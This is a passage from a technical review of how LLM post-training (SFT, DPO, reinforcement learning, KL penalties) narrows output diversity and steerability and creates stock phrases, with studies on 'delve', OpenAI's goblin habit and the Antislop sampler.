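Reward training changes an answer's logit at a rate proportional to the answer's probability times its advantage, which is how much better it is than average. Probability matters because training uses only the answers sampled from the model, and common answers are sampled more often. The log of the odds between two answers changes at the difference between their rates, so a common answer pulls ahead of an equally good rare one when both are better than average.

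In the earlier example, the correct solutions have probabilities of 30% and 2%, and the average reward is 0.32. Both have an advantage of 0.68, but the common solution's score rises 15 times as fast (a rate of 0.204 versus 0.014). If training follows these equations until wrong answers make up 1% of the output, the ratio of the common solution's probability to the rare one's grows from 15 to 1 to about 200 to 1. The rare solution ends at about 0.5%, below its original 2%, although it received the full reward every time. The optimum with a KL penalty would have given it 6%.

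Sinha and colleagues also ran a test on a grid where two outcomes earned the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and only 7 to the other. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method that scores each sample against others in its group, with an entropy bonus. Early in training, samples reached both outcomes, but eventually almost all of them ended at the one with more paths. Language may create similar imbalances, since some ideas have many more natural phrasings than others.

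The paper's claim that collapse is inevitable is too strong. If every answer has the same reward, all advantages are 0 and the equations predict no change. When wrong answers are present, the odds between good answers widen, but more and more slowly as the wrong answers disappear. The paper's abstract also gives a different rule, in which the log-odds change in proportion to the reward difference alone. Under that rule, the odds between equally good answers would stay the same.

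A more important limit is that adding a KL penalty changes Sinha and colleagues' equation. They state that the equation holds regardless of KL regularisation as long as the objective remains expected return, but the penalty changes the objective. It adds a term that counteracts drift in the model's odds away from the reference model's. Elsewhere in the paper, they acknowledge that the penalty opposes collapse, though they say it needs careful tuning and don't regard it as a cure.

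An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues suggests that the counterweight often fails in practice. They asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the correct format. The optimum would keep the original odds between the two numbers. But with ordinary training, across several values of β, all but one run ended up producing only one number. Most settled on 1, which the model already favoured. The others settled on 2, which the optimum cannot explain because it never reverses the odds between answers with equal rewards. How training unfolded must have mattered, perhaps because one number gained an early lead by chance and further updates enlarged it.

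### Why a possible answer may never appear

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*. They prove that training with a KL penalty cannot cause collapse as long as the reference model gives every output some probability. The optimum multiplies each reference probability by exp(r(y)/β), which is always positive, so it has full support, meaning that every output keeps a nonzero probability.

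The proof is correct, but it uses a different meaning of collapse. Full support doesn't distinguish a varied model from a repetitive one. Even a model that tells the same coffee joke five times in a row can have full support, because exp(z_i) is positive for every token, however low its score. Juneja and colleagues note that the optimum concentrates on the highest-reward outputs as the penalty weight approaches 0. They also caution that training may not find an equilibrium even though one exists in their setup.

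What a user sees depends on the size of the probability. The chance that an answer with probability p appears at least once in n samples is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

In the typicality example, the least common of the three answers fell from 20% to 0.2%. A user who draws 50 samples would almost certainly see it at 20%, but has about a one in ten chance at 0.2% and would need roughly 1,400 samples for a 95% chance. If its odds were 1 to 10^43, it would almost certainly not appear even if a billion people each requested a billion samples.

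A model trained with a KL penalty can miss many valid answers at ordinary sample sizes. Sinha and colleagues trained a small Gemma model using GRPO with a KL penalty on three kinds of puzzle that have many valid solutions. Samples from the trained model covered only about 16%, 32% and 10% of those solutions. The paper doesn't report coverage before training, so some of the missing solutions may have been rare from the start.

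A language model gives every possible answer some probability, but that probability depends on the prompt. An answer that almost never appears in response to one prompt may be much more likely in response to another. Verbalized Sampling relies on this difference by asking the model for several answers together with their probabilities.

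## Which training stages remove variety, and whether the ability is lost

Reward training can concentrate a model on its typical answers, but much of the variety may be lost before that stage. Researchers can find when the loss occurs by measuring the variety of the same model's answers after each stage of post-training. These measurements show only how the model responds to ordinary prompts, so researchers need a different experiment to test whether it can still give the missing answers on request.

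### Three training routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, all descended from one base model. The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, while the Instruct models answer directly. Both kinds went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

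Each model gave 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, which included summaries, mathematics, programming, stories and value-laden questions. The table shows how much of the base model's mean embedding distance each stage removed, averaged over the tasks. The researchers deleted the written reasoning before measuring distance, so the figures cover only the final answers.

| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
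|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7% | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of variety happened at SFT, while Instruct's happened in two steps. Both ended at almost the same level, with an average Vendi score of about 1.8, down from about 3.4 for the base model. The study sampled all the models at a temperature of 0.6. The base model was only slightly more varied at its recommended temperature of 1.0 (0.37, up from 0.32), but the study did not run this check on the trained models.

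The RL-Zero models kept their variety partly because training improved them less. They solved 50% to 61% of the school mathematics problems on the first try, compared with 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. A model judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. The amount of variety they kept also depended on the type of reward. Models rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety, and those rewarded for working code kept 88%. These models stayed close to the base model even though Olmo 3's reinforcement learning had no KL penalty to keep them there.

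The loss was steep on value-laden questions. On prompts from PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people from many countries gave feedback to chatbots, Think and Instruct each kept 22% of the base model's variety. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, Think kept 21% and Instruct 33%. Karouzos and colleagues describe these as Think's steepest losses, but it kept only 20% on short news summaries. The PRISM loss may matter more, since a reader loses little if sixteen summaries of one article agree.

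On PRISM, the contradiction score was 1.09 for the base model, 1.04 for Think and 0.95 for Instruct. Think's answers therefore still contradicted one another slightly more than they agreed, but the score does not show which positions disappeared.

### Training data and training method

Think and Instruct went through the same kinds of training but with different examples. Think's SFT data was about 2.3 million answers with written reasoning from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Two teachers that write in similar ways give a model a narrow range to copy. Instruct's 2.2 million examples came from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.

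The comparison does not isolate the effect of the data, because Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after its own SFT. The first round of SFT left 38% of the base model's variety and the second raised that to 62%, so the 38% loss in the table is the net result of both. SFT can evidently increase variety as well as reduce it. But any further training might restore some variety to a collapsed model, so measuring the effect of the data would require training the base model separately on each set.

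The benefit of the broader data was also uneven. After SFT, Instruct kept 92% of the base model's variety on TruthfulQA, compared with 34% for Think, but on PRISM the figures were 35% and 25%. On two tasks, Instruct was less varied than Think. DPO then removed much of the variety that the broader data had preserved. Karouzos and colleagues advise developers who value variety to avoid training on examples from only one or two teachers. Their results support this for SFT but suggest that later stages can cancel the gain.

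The stage that removes the most variety also differs among other models. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step, in the earlier OLMo 2 family. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SFT cut it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO had the larger effect (25.6%, against 14.9% for SFT).

Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, measured variety without embeddings. They gave a separate base model several answers to one prompt, and the score was low if the earlier answers helped it predict the next one. A second factor lowered the score for incoherent text. For the smaller OLMo 2 model, the score fell at SFT, then fell further at DPO and at reinforcement learning. The loss of variety is therefore not just an artifact of the encoders that most studies use.

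Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, examine whether the favourite answers come from the base model. They trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which mentioned the five topics they tested or the usual images for them. The trained model still had a clear favourite image for four of the five topics.

They then added one new metaphor per topic to the training data. When the metaphor used the image that was already the model's most common, that image rose to between 48% and 92% of the answers. When it used the sixth most common image, that image reached only 1% to 12%. A single example comparing time to a sandwich had no effect, and the model still compared time to a river most often.

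Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify a model's preferences but cannot introduce new ones, and that more varied data may not solve the problem. The first claim is too strong, because five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor were enough to establish a preference for it. A teacher model's habits can appear far more often than that in millions of examples. The two studies are compatible if the preferred phrasings come from the base model and the data determine how strongly they dominate.

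Fortier and colleagues also report that suitable prompts can make a base model converge on similar outputs, much as an assistant does. Some of the base model's variety on ordinary prompts may therefore come from text that strays from the request. If so, part of the drop in variety during supervised fine-tuning (SFT) occurs because the model learns to answer the question.

### More varied words, less varied content

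On PRISM, lexical diversity rose from 0.24 for the base model to 0.74 for Think, while mean embedding distance fell from 0.41 to 0.09. The stories discussed earlier changed in the same way. Sixteen fluent paraphrases of one point can score well on lexical diversity. A base model may score badly even if its answers cover different subjects, because base models tend to repeat phrases within a long text.

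On school mathematics, both measures fell, from 0.45 to 0.32 for wording and from 0.17 to 0.05 for meaning. Reinforcement learning, Think's last training stage, made the wording more uniform on nearly every task but slightly raised embedding distance on most. A developer who tracked only vocabulary would have misread both the large loss of variety in meaning and the small recovery.

### Lost errors and lost alternatives

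Karouzos and colleagues attribute to Lake, Choi and Durrett the reply that models lose variety only because they make fewer errors. Karouzos and colleagues test this on six tasks by comparing all answers with only the correct ones. The table shows the embedding distances for the base model and the final Instruct model.

| Test | Base, all | Base, correct | Instruct, all | Instruct, correct | Fall among correct as share of total |
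|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions with format rules (IFEval) | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 91% |
| Algebra | 0.146 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 70% |
| School mathematics | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 65% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 62% |
| Geometry | 0.198 | 0.145 | 0.101 | 0.087 | 60% |
| Programming problems (HumanEval) | 0.411 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 10% |

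On HumanEval, most of the base model's variety came from programs that failed, and its correct programs were already much alike. On IFEval, its correct answers were nearly as varied as all its answers taken together, so almost all the variety lost in later training was among correct answers.

The paper's own summary gives somewhat different shares, including the 83% mentioned earlier for IFEval, 57% to 64% for mathematics and 38% for MBPP. The MBPP figure is hard to reconcile with the averages in the paper's appendix, which imply 62% for Instruct and 65% for Think. A comparison of program structure also points to real narrowing on MBPP. The average structural distance between correct programs fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.69 for Instruct and 0.59 for Think. On HumanEval, the distance started at 0.59 and barely changed.

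The split is also approximate because the "correct" columns count a problem only if a model solved it at least twice in 16 tries. The base model did so on fewer problems, and probably on easier ones, where solutions tend to resemble each other. This would make its correct answers look less varied than they would be on the full set, so the shares may understate the narrowing.

Lake and colleagues' reply is therefore right about HumanEval but mostly wrong about IFEval. It is also wrong about TruthfulQA, where Think lost 79% of the base model's variety without becoming more accurate (8.6%, against 10.0% for the base model, by the study's strict scoring). Nobody can make the same split for stories and contested questions, because they have no answer key.

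Variety among correct answers also seems to make majority voting more useful. One RL-Zero model and the Think model without its written reasoning both solved about 49% of the algebra problems, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied. Taking the majority vote of 16 answers raised the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 points and the Think model's by 7.

### Whether written reasoning causes the narrowing

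Reasoning before answering might lead a model to the same conclusion each time. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning section into each Think model's output, which made it answer immediately. On the 12 tasks other than summarisation, the final model's average embedding distance was 0.118 both with and without reasoning, compared with 0.313 for the base model. Without reasoning, accuracy fell by 18 points on school mathematics and 32 points on geometry.

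Without reasoning, the model recovered some variety in two summarization tasks, although the paper states that variety never recovered. For summaries of Reddit posts, the distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. For one set of news articles, it rose from 0.091 to 0.220. Quality also fell. A judge preferred the model's news summaries to human-written reference summaries 98% of the time with reasoning, but 50% of the time without it. Some of the recovered variety may therefore consist of bad summaries.

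Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the collapse lies in the model's weights and that no change at the time of use can fully repair it. The experiment supports the first claim for most tasks, although it does not show how much the reasoning itself varies. The second claim goes beyond the evidence, because the experiment tested only one such change, removing the reasoning. None of the prompts asked a model for a different point of view, so the study measured only what the models do by default.

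### Training a model to take one side

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes default collapse from the loss of steerability, because a model could favour one view by default and still express others well when asked. An assistant that usually suggests recipes with meat has a narrow default, which does little harm if it switches when someone mentions being vegan. If it keeps suggesting meat, it has also lost steerability.

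Their questions come from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday dilemmas, each with two reasonable answers. The questions cover six dimensions from Geert Hofstede's research on national cultures, such as individual choice versus group loyalty. One question, on attitudes to uncertainty, asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model toward each side, for 12 runs per model. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1. They held out about half of the questions from training, including all those on work and family.

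They then gave the trained models three multiple-choice tests. In the default test, they asked the question neutrally. In the steering test, they described one side as a principle and told the model to follow it without exception. In the recognition test, they described the same principle but asked only which answer fits it, adding that the model's own preference was not the issue. In the last two tests, the model succeeded on a question only if it answered correctly for both sides. The researchers also removed the answer options and had another model rate the free-text replies from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral.

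| Llama 3.1 on unseen questions | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions toward both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises the answers for both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Free text: default agreement with the trained side | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Free text: agreement with the requested side | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

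After one-sided SFT, the model chose the trained answer on almost every question, whichever side the instructions named. The results were nearly the same on questions about work and family, topics it had never seen in training, so it had learned a general leaning rather than memorizing specific answers.

Much more of the ability survived in free text. When the instructions named the side opposed to training, the agreement score fell from 6.28 to 5.12, still well above neutral. A model that almost never picked the opposing option could usually still argue for it. The 0.9% figure therefore describes a failure on multiple-choice questions, the format used in training, not a complete loss of the point of view.

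### How the two losses come apart

The strength of the KL penalty affects default variety and steerability differently. With DPO, default variety collapsed almost completely at every setting, but steerability stayed above 80% at a penalty weight of 2 and fell below 25% at a weight of 0.05. (Dierking and colleagues write β for the inverse of this weight.) A developer may therefore be able to set a firm default without giving up steerability.

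With RLHF, the model chose the trained side by default on 52% of questions at a penalty weight of 0.2 and on 92% at 0.001. Steerability on multiple-choice questions declined during training at every setting, and faster with a weaker penalty. In free text, the loss of steerability followed the length of training. Final agreement with the requested side was lower at a weight of 0.1 (4.31) than at 0.001 (5.38), so a weaker penalty did not always make the model less steerable.

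The RLHF results on multiple-choice questions are also less reliable. The test compares the probabilities of the letters A and B, but after RLHF these two letters together held only 13% to 41% of the probability on average. The SFT result doesn't have this weakness, because steerability was still no higher than 0.9% in the six SFT runs that kept at least 80% of the probability on the two letters.

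Disagreement in the training data gave little protection. When the researchers reversed the preferred answer on a random quarter of the training questions, the trained model still chose the majority side 93% of the time by default, about the same as with unanimous data. With a 55–45 split, it chose the majority side 70% of the time. The amplification began in the reward model, which usually scored the majority side higher even on new questions. Each question had only one label, so the reward model could learn the majority's general rule and treat the exceptions as noise.

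### Cannot or will not

A model might fail to follow an instruction because it can't tell which answer fits, or because it can tell but gives its trained answer anyway. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" and "won't" failures, and the recognition test distinguishes them. By this test, most failures were of the "can't" kind. Recognition and steerability fell at similar rates during training, and when a model failed to recognise the right answers to a question, it rarely followed the instructions on it. On a smaller group of questions, models recognised the right answers but didn't follow the instructions.

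The researchers then trained the collapsed Llama models on recognition questions alone. Both abilities rose above 90% after a few updates, and the models mostly kept the default from one-sided training. The recognition training did weaken that default in some runs, including one where the model afterwards gave the trained side on only 35% of questions.

The quick recovery and the free-text results both suggest that one-sided training had blocked access to the other side's answers without erasing what the model knew about them. The word "can't" may also overstate the problem. Recognition questions offer the same two answers as the training questions, so a model with a strong habit of choosing one will fail the test even if it understands both.

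The repair also does not prove that recognition makes steering work. The steering and recognition prompts are worded alike, and both require the model to match an answer to a stated principle, so practice at one task may simply carry over to the other. Dierking and colleagues acknowledge the similar wording and do not claim to have established a cause.

A second experiment weakens the link between steerability and recognition. The researchers repeated the SFT runs on 719 political questions from Pew surveys, training models toward the majority view of either very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans. Steerability fell from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Recognition training then raised both to about 65%, while the default stayed at 90%. This training worked in both experiments, although the two abilities had declined together only in the first.

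### Limits as a model of commercial training

Dierking and colleagues say their experiments are not meant to describe deployed models. Each run trained a model for three passes on a few hundred questions, always in the same format and usually with every label on the same side. Commercial post-training mixes many tasks and values, and often includes instructions to adopt a role or viewpoint, which resemble the recognition training that repaired the damage. They ran each setting only once, so the study does not measure how much the results would vary by chance.

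There is some evidence of a milder loss in released models. Dierking and colleagues cite Sorensen and colleagues, who found that instruction-tuned models were less steerable than their base models across many tasks. In van Nuenen's study of relationship advice, commercial models asked to take the forum's perspective moved only partway toward it.

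## How stock phrases arise and how they are removed

Post-training can narrow the range of a model's wording as well as its opinions. Readers came to treat words such as "delve" and "underscore" as signs of AI writing because chat models used them far more often than people did. A model can develop this kind of habit without losing any vocabulary if training repeatedly gives one wording a small advantage.

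### Words that raters prefer

*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compares the base and assistant versions of a small Llama 3.2 model to find words that post-training made more common. Both versions continued the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. The verb "underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words in the base model's text and 124.9 times in the assistant's. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 per million, but the exact ratio means little because the base model used the word only about once. The assistant used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of them significantly more often than the human authors did in the real second halves.

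Juzek and Ward then tested whether raters like such words. They had the assistant write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from keywords. They discarded versions with notorious words such as "delve", then picked 30 pairs of similar length in which one version contained many more of the newly identified words. Of the 400 people they recruited, 90% were in Africa, because AI companies often hire raters in poorer English-speaking countries. After they removed careless responses, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 ratings favoured the version with more of the words.

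This result is weaker than it looks. The main test treats the ratings as independent, but each person gave up to 20 of them, and each of the 30 pairs received about 135. A second analysis accounts for these repeated ratings, but it tests whether the share differs from 0%, when it should test against 50%, the share expected if people had no preference. Its figures imply a 95% range of about 49.3% to 55.5%, which includes 50%.

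Even a slight preference could matter, because reward training amplifies it. By the earlier formula, if two answers start out equally likely and 52.4% of raters prefer one, that answer ends up with 72% of the probability at β = 0.1. The effect of any single word would be smaller, since the pairs differed in many words.

Raters also seem to turn against words they recognise. When the wordier version of a pair contained "nuanced", people chose it only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) describes an earlier experiment as inconclusive. In that experiment, participants in India preferred abstracts without the fashionable words when the alternative had "delve" in its first sentence. Human feedback may therefore create a verbal habit in a model, then help to remove it once raters recognise it.

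The earlier study also looked for causes in the training data and in the raters' English. "Delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words in medical abstracts between 2020 and 2024. ChatGPT used it and 20 similar words far more often than they appear in likely sources of training data, including Wikipedia, news and older scientific abstracts. Juzek and Ward found no variety of English in which the words were especially common, which counts against the popular theory that they come from the English of raters in countries such as Nigeria. However, each of their samples held only about a million words.

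Human feedback cannot explain every habit, and the Llama comparison does not isolate its effect, because the assistant had also gone through SFT. Parikh tracked a one-word stock answer, common to many models, through the training of an OLMo model. The word appeared in only 395 of 2.15 million SFT examples, but SFT made it the model's top answer, with a 14% share. DPO then cut that share to 7%, and reinforcement learning cut it to 2%.

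### How "goblin" spread through OpenAI's models

Developers can examine rewards and training data that outsiders never see. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, the company checked the model's verbal habits in November 2025 and found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the model's launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

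The source became clearer with GPT-5.4. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, which was instructed to use playful language and show enthusiasm for knowledge. This personality produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", a rate per response about 78 times that of all other responses.

The instructions did not mention goblins, so OpenAI looked at the rewards. It compared answers to the same training task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with those words higher, though this figure does not show how much higher. Reinforcement learning often credits every token in a high-scoring answer equally, so a creature word can be reinforced because the answer's playful tone scored well, in addition to any direct reward for the word itself.

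The habit then spread beyond the personality. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. Reuse of the model's own output could spread the habit further. Some high-scoring answers contained creature words, the model used those words more often, and developers used model-written answers as examples for SFT. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's SFT data. The model had also developed a habit of mentioning raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

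OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures and filtered creature words out of training data. These fixes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had already started training. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI gave Codex, its programming tool, an instruction that suppresses these mentions.

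The account does not include the most direct test, retraining the same model without the reward. The evidence for each step is still unusually specific, and GPT-5.5 shows that removing a personality does not remove a habit that has entered the training data. Typicality bias, the preference for familiar text, is a poor explanation here because goblins are unusual in answers about software.

### Old habits and new ones in late 2026

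*AI Tells* (Druck, 2026) compares 10,000 human articles from before ChatGPT with 90,000 articles that nine GPT, Claude and Gemini models wrote on the same topics, to see whether such habits are disappearing. The study defines a "tell" as a word, short phrase or pattern with gaps that a model uses at least twice as often as the human writers, subject to a minimum frequency. Druck is chief AI officer at Graphite, a digital marketing agency that has published the articles and counts.

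The study found nearly 13,000 tells, which are phrases that models use much more often than people do, and 65% of them belonged to only one of the three model families. GPT-6 Astra relied on corrections such as "rather than" and "not simply", Claude Opus 5 on superlatives such as "single most", and Gemini 3.1 Pro on formal transitions such as "furthermore". The 65% figure may exaggerate the differences, because a phrase counts as unique to one family if that family uses it 2.1 times as often as people do and another uses it 1.9 times as often.

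The best-known tells are fading. Over successive versions, the average strength of 11 of them, including "delve", fell by 21% to 50%, depending on the model family. Astra used em dashes 88% less often than the human writers. But it had about 3,700 tells, slightly more than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, and only 45% of the tells found in either model appeared in both. For example, Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, and Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol.

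Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026), an October update, added Claude Opus 5.5. The model used 0.015 em dashes per 1,000 words, down from 2.92 for Opus 5, according to Franzen (2026) in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*. Opus 5 had used them about as often as people do.

| Measure | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tells | 2,666 | 2,548 | about 3,700 |
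| Distance from human word frequencies | 0.064 | 0.052 | 0.109 |
| Mannered prose (human articles: 6.65) | 16.75 | 10.57 | 7.91 |

The mannered prose score measures, from 0 to 100, how much a text uses metaphor and flourish in place of direct statement. Claude Opus 5 assigned the scores, so they depend on one model's judgment. Which model writes most like a person also depends on the measure, since Astra comes closest on mannered prose but is furthest away in word frequencies.

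Opus 5.5 has only 4% fewer tells than Opus 5, partly because new ones have replaced the old. Compared with Opus 5, it uses "is genuinely" one twenty-sixth as often but "can help you" eight times as often. It also uses "this matters" 116 times as often as the human writers. Druck told Franzen that developers have probably targeted some famous tells, but this is a guess.

Every model received one fixed prompt, with no instruction to imitate people or avoid particular phrases, so the counts measure default behaviour in web articles. The total is also a crude guide to how repetitive a text feels, because it counts a tell used at twice the human rate the same as one used at 100 times that rate.

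### Habits that are rare in human writing

Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, found many unusual combinations of words in text from nine frontier and near-frontier models. This suggests that stock phrases are not simply the most common human phrasings, learned too well, because a model that had overlearned common phrasings should produce few unusual combinations.

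Researchers collected casual conversations, programming sessions and school essays, and counted pairs of adjacent words that never occurred in a large reference collection. The reference was film subtitles for conversations, an online question-and-answer site for programming, and Wikipedia for essays. In the essays, all nine models used such pairs more often than students given the same assignments.

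A model might use rare word pairs because it has unusual things to say. To separate wording from content, Clark and colleagues machine-translated each sentence into Japanese and back into English. The results kept roughly the same meaning but contained fewer unattested pairs, so the models could have used more common wording. Translation itself tends to replace unusual wording with common wording, which would produce some of this drop for any text. But the drop was small or absent for the Olmo 3 base model, larger for the Instruct model, and as large for Think, the reasoning version, as for the frontier models. Translation alone cannot explain that increase, which points to post-training as the cause.

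A phrase can be rare in general and routine for a model. In one programming session, Claude Opus 5 wrote that every test was "verified red against the original", meaning that the test failed on the old code, and used such wording four times. The study measured how rare phrases were but did not count how often each model repeated the same rare phrase. Graphite did count repetition, and found that Claude Opus 5 used "less like a … and more like" about 105 times as often as people did.

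Sharpening can still produce some habits that are rare among people. Suppose a thousand names would suit a princess in a story, and one is twice as probable as each of the others. People would seldom choose it, because its probability is only 0.2%. Raising the probabilities to the tenth power and renormalising gives it about 51%. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) found that Google's Gemma 3 12B used the name "Elara" more than 85,000 times as often as people do. Something similar may explain this, since the name could be the most likely choice in its context and still be very rare in English. This explanation works less well for the unattested pairs, because sharpening should favour the more common of two ways to express the same meaning.

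Clark and colleagues propose another pressure. Training on mathematics and programming rewards correct results, and a limit on length may teach a model to compress its language even when readers would benefit from a few more words. They tested this on a small Qwen model that turned structured descriptions of events into sentences. It could write either "the book that the professor wrote" or "the book the professor wrote". Both were correct, but each token cost λ points of reward. If the shorter version saves Δ tokens, the optimum with a KL penalty of weight β multiplies the odds in its favour by

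exp(λΔ/β).

With β = 0.04 and one token saved, the odds of the shorter wording rise by a factor of about 1.3 at λ = 0.01 and about 12 at λ = 0.1. When trained without a KL penalty, the model left out "that" more than 98% of the time at every positive λ, whereas people vary their choice with the context. The model also left out "that" in new constructions where it is optional. Of four unrelated constructions, the preference for shorter wording spread to only one, and only without the KL penalty.

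The experiment shows that a length penalty can change grammar, but not that commercial developers' penalties caused the rare phrases. It also cannot explain stock phrases such as "this matters", which add words. The pattern is not permanent, since Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult language.

### Reducing "not X, but Y"

Some habits are sentence patterns, which are harder to remove than single words because their wording varies. One of the most familiar denies one description and replaces it with a grander one, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026), whose title uses the classical term for self-correction, compared three sizes of Claude model with human writers in seven genres.

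In speeches, the models used the pattern 33.5 times per 10,000 words, compared with 14.9 for people. In informal answers to questions, they used it less than people did (1.3 against 8.2). The other five genres showed no significant difference, and these two differences would no longer be significant after correcting for testing seven genres. Most of the human speeches were also at least a century old. These tentative results suggest that the same model can overuse a pattern in one genre and underuse it in another.

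The simplest remedy is to tell the model to avoid the pattern. Boggia had the Claude models write Italian texts with and without a one-line instruction to make affirmative statements and avoid the pattern. On average, the instruction reduced the rate by 72% in speeches, 70% in arguments and 48% in promotional texts, though the last figure is statistically uncertain. Speeches and arguments ended up at 10.9 and 17.2 uses per 10,000 words, close to the estimated human rates of 14 and 12. But the two larger models stopped using the pattern altogether, while the smallest only halved its use, so an instruction that brings the average close to the human rate may suit none of the models.

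Boggia also trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer can attach to a model or remove. The first version, for the open model Qwen2.5-7B, used DPO on 570 pairs of emphatic and plain texts. It learned to rank the training pairs, but the rate in new texts rose from 60.3 to 68.9. The second used SFT on 797 plain texts and cut the rate by 98%, from 75.4 to 1.7.

A developer can multiply the adapter's weights by a number between 0 and 1 to get a partial effect. The table gives the resulting rates per 10,000 words.

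| Adapter strength | Speeches | Promotional texts | Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.5 | 68.5 | 51.3 |
| 0.25 | 33.3 | 96.0 | 38.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 32.7 | 37.5 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 7.7 | 12.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 14.1 | 0 |

Arguments reach the estimated human rate at a strength of 0.75, but at that strength the pattern is absent from speeches. Promotional texts get worse before they improve as the strength increases. With only two prompts per genre and six texts per prompt, the exact settings are unreliable, but one strength clearly does not suit every genre. Boggia did not measure whether the adapter changed the texts' content.

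Two other methods need no training. Generating six drafts and keeping the one with the fewest stock phrases cut the overall rate from 59.9 to 20.9, and rewriting the draft in a second pass cut it to zero. Both require extra computation, and rewriting can also alter the argument, as the studies of revision found.

### Banning phrases with Antislop

A developer could forbid the tokens that begin an unwanted phrase, but this also blocks harmless words. If the model writes "catatonic" as "cat" plus "atonic", banning "cat" blocks every other word that starts with that token. When Paech and colleagues banned 8,000 patterns this way, a model judge's score for Gemma's writing fell from 68 to 28 out of 100.

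The Antislop sampler waits until the whole phrase has appeared. It then returns to the phrase's first token, multiplies that token's probability by 10^(−10s), where s is the strength of the ban, and samples again. It also discards any token much less probable than the most likely remaining one, so that the phrase is not replaced with nonsense.

Paech and colleagues illustrate the method with an essay on tapestry weaving. After "The art of", the token "Tapestry" has a probability of 0.99 and the next most likely, "Mural", has 0.0005. With s = 0.2, the probability of "Tapestry" falls to 0.0099. "Mural" is still less than a tenth as probable, so the rule discards it and the model writes "Tapestry". In a story where "tapestry" had a probability of 0.5 and "mixture" 0.2, the same ban would reduce "tapestry" to 0.005, less than a tenth of the probability of "mixture", and the rule would discard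 "tapestry". The ban therefore removes a habitual metaphor but leaves the word available when the subject requires it.

At full strength, the sampler removed every listed phrase, and it can also block sentence patterns such as "It's not X, it's Y". Its main drawback is that it slows generation, because each time it goes back, it discards text the model has already generated. Text output per second fell by 69% with 1,000 banned patterns and by 96% with 8,000. Those lists are very long, and a shorter one should slow generation less.

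To avoid this cost, Paech and colleagues trained the suppression into the model. Each time the sampler went back, they recorded the rejected token and several acceptable alternatives. For a princess's name, the rejected token might begin "Elara", and the alternatives might begin "Nadia" or "Freya". Their method, final token preference optimization (FTPO), adjusts the model at that one position. If Δ is the amount by which an alternative's score exceeds the rejected token's, the training loss for that alternative is

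w · log(1 + exp(m − Δ)).

The margin m is the desired lead of the alternative over the rejected token. The weight w shrinks to 0 as Δ approaches m, so training stops widening the lead once it reaches m. Two further penalties limit changes to the scores, a loose one for the rejected token and its alternatives and a strict one for the rest of the vocabulary.

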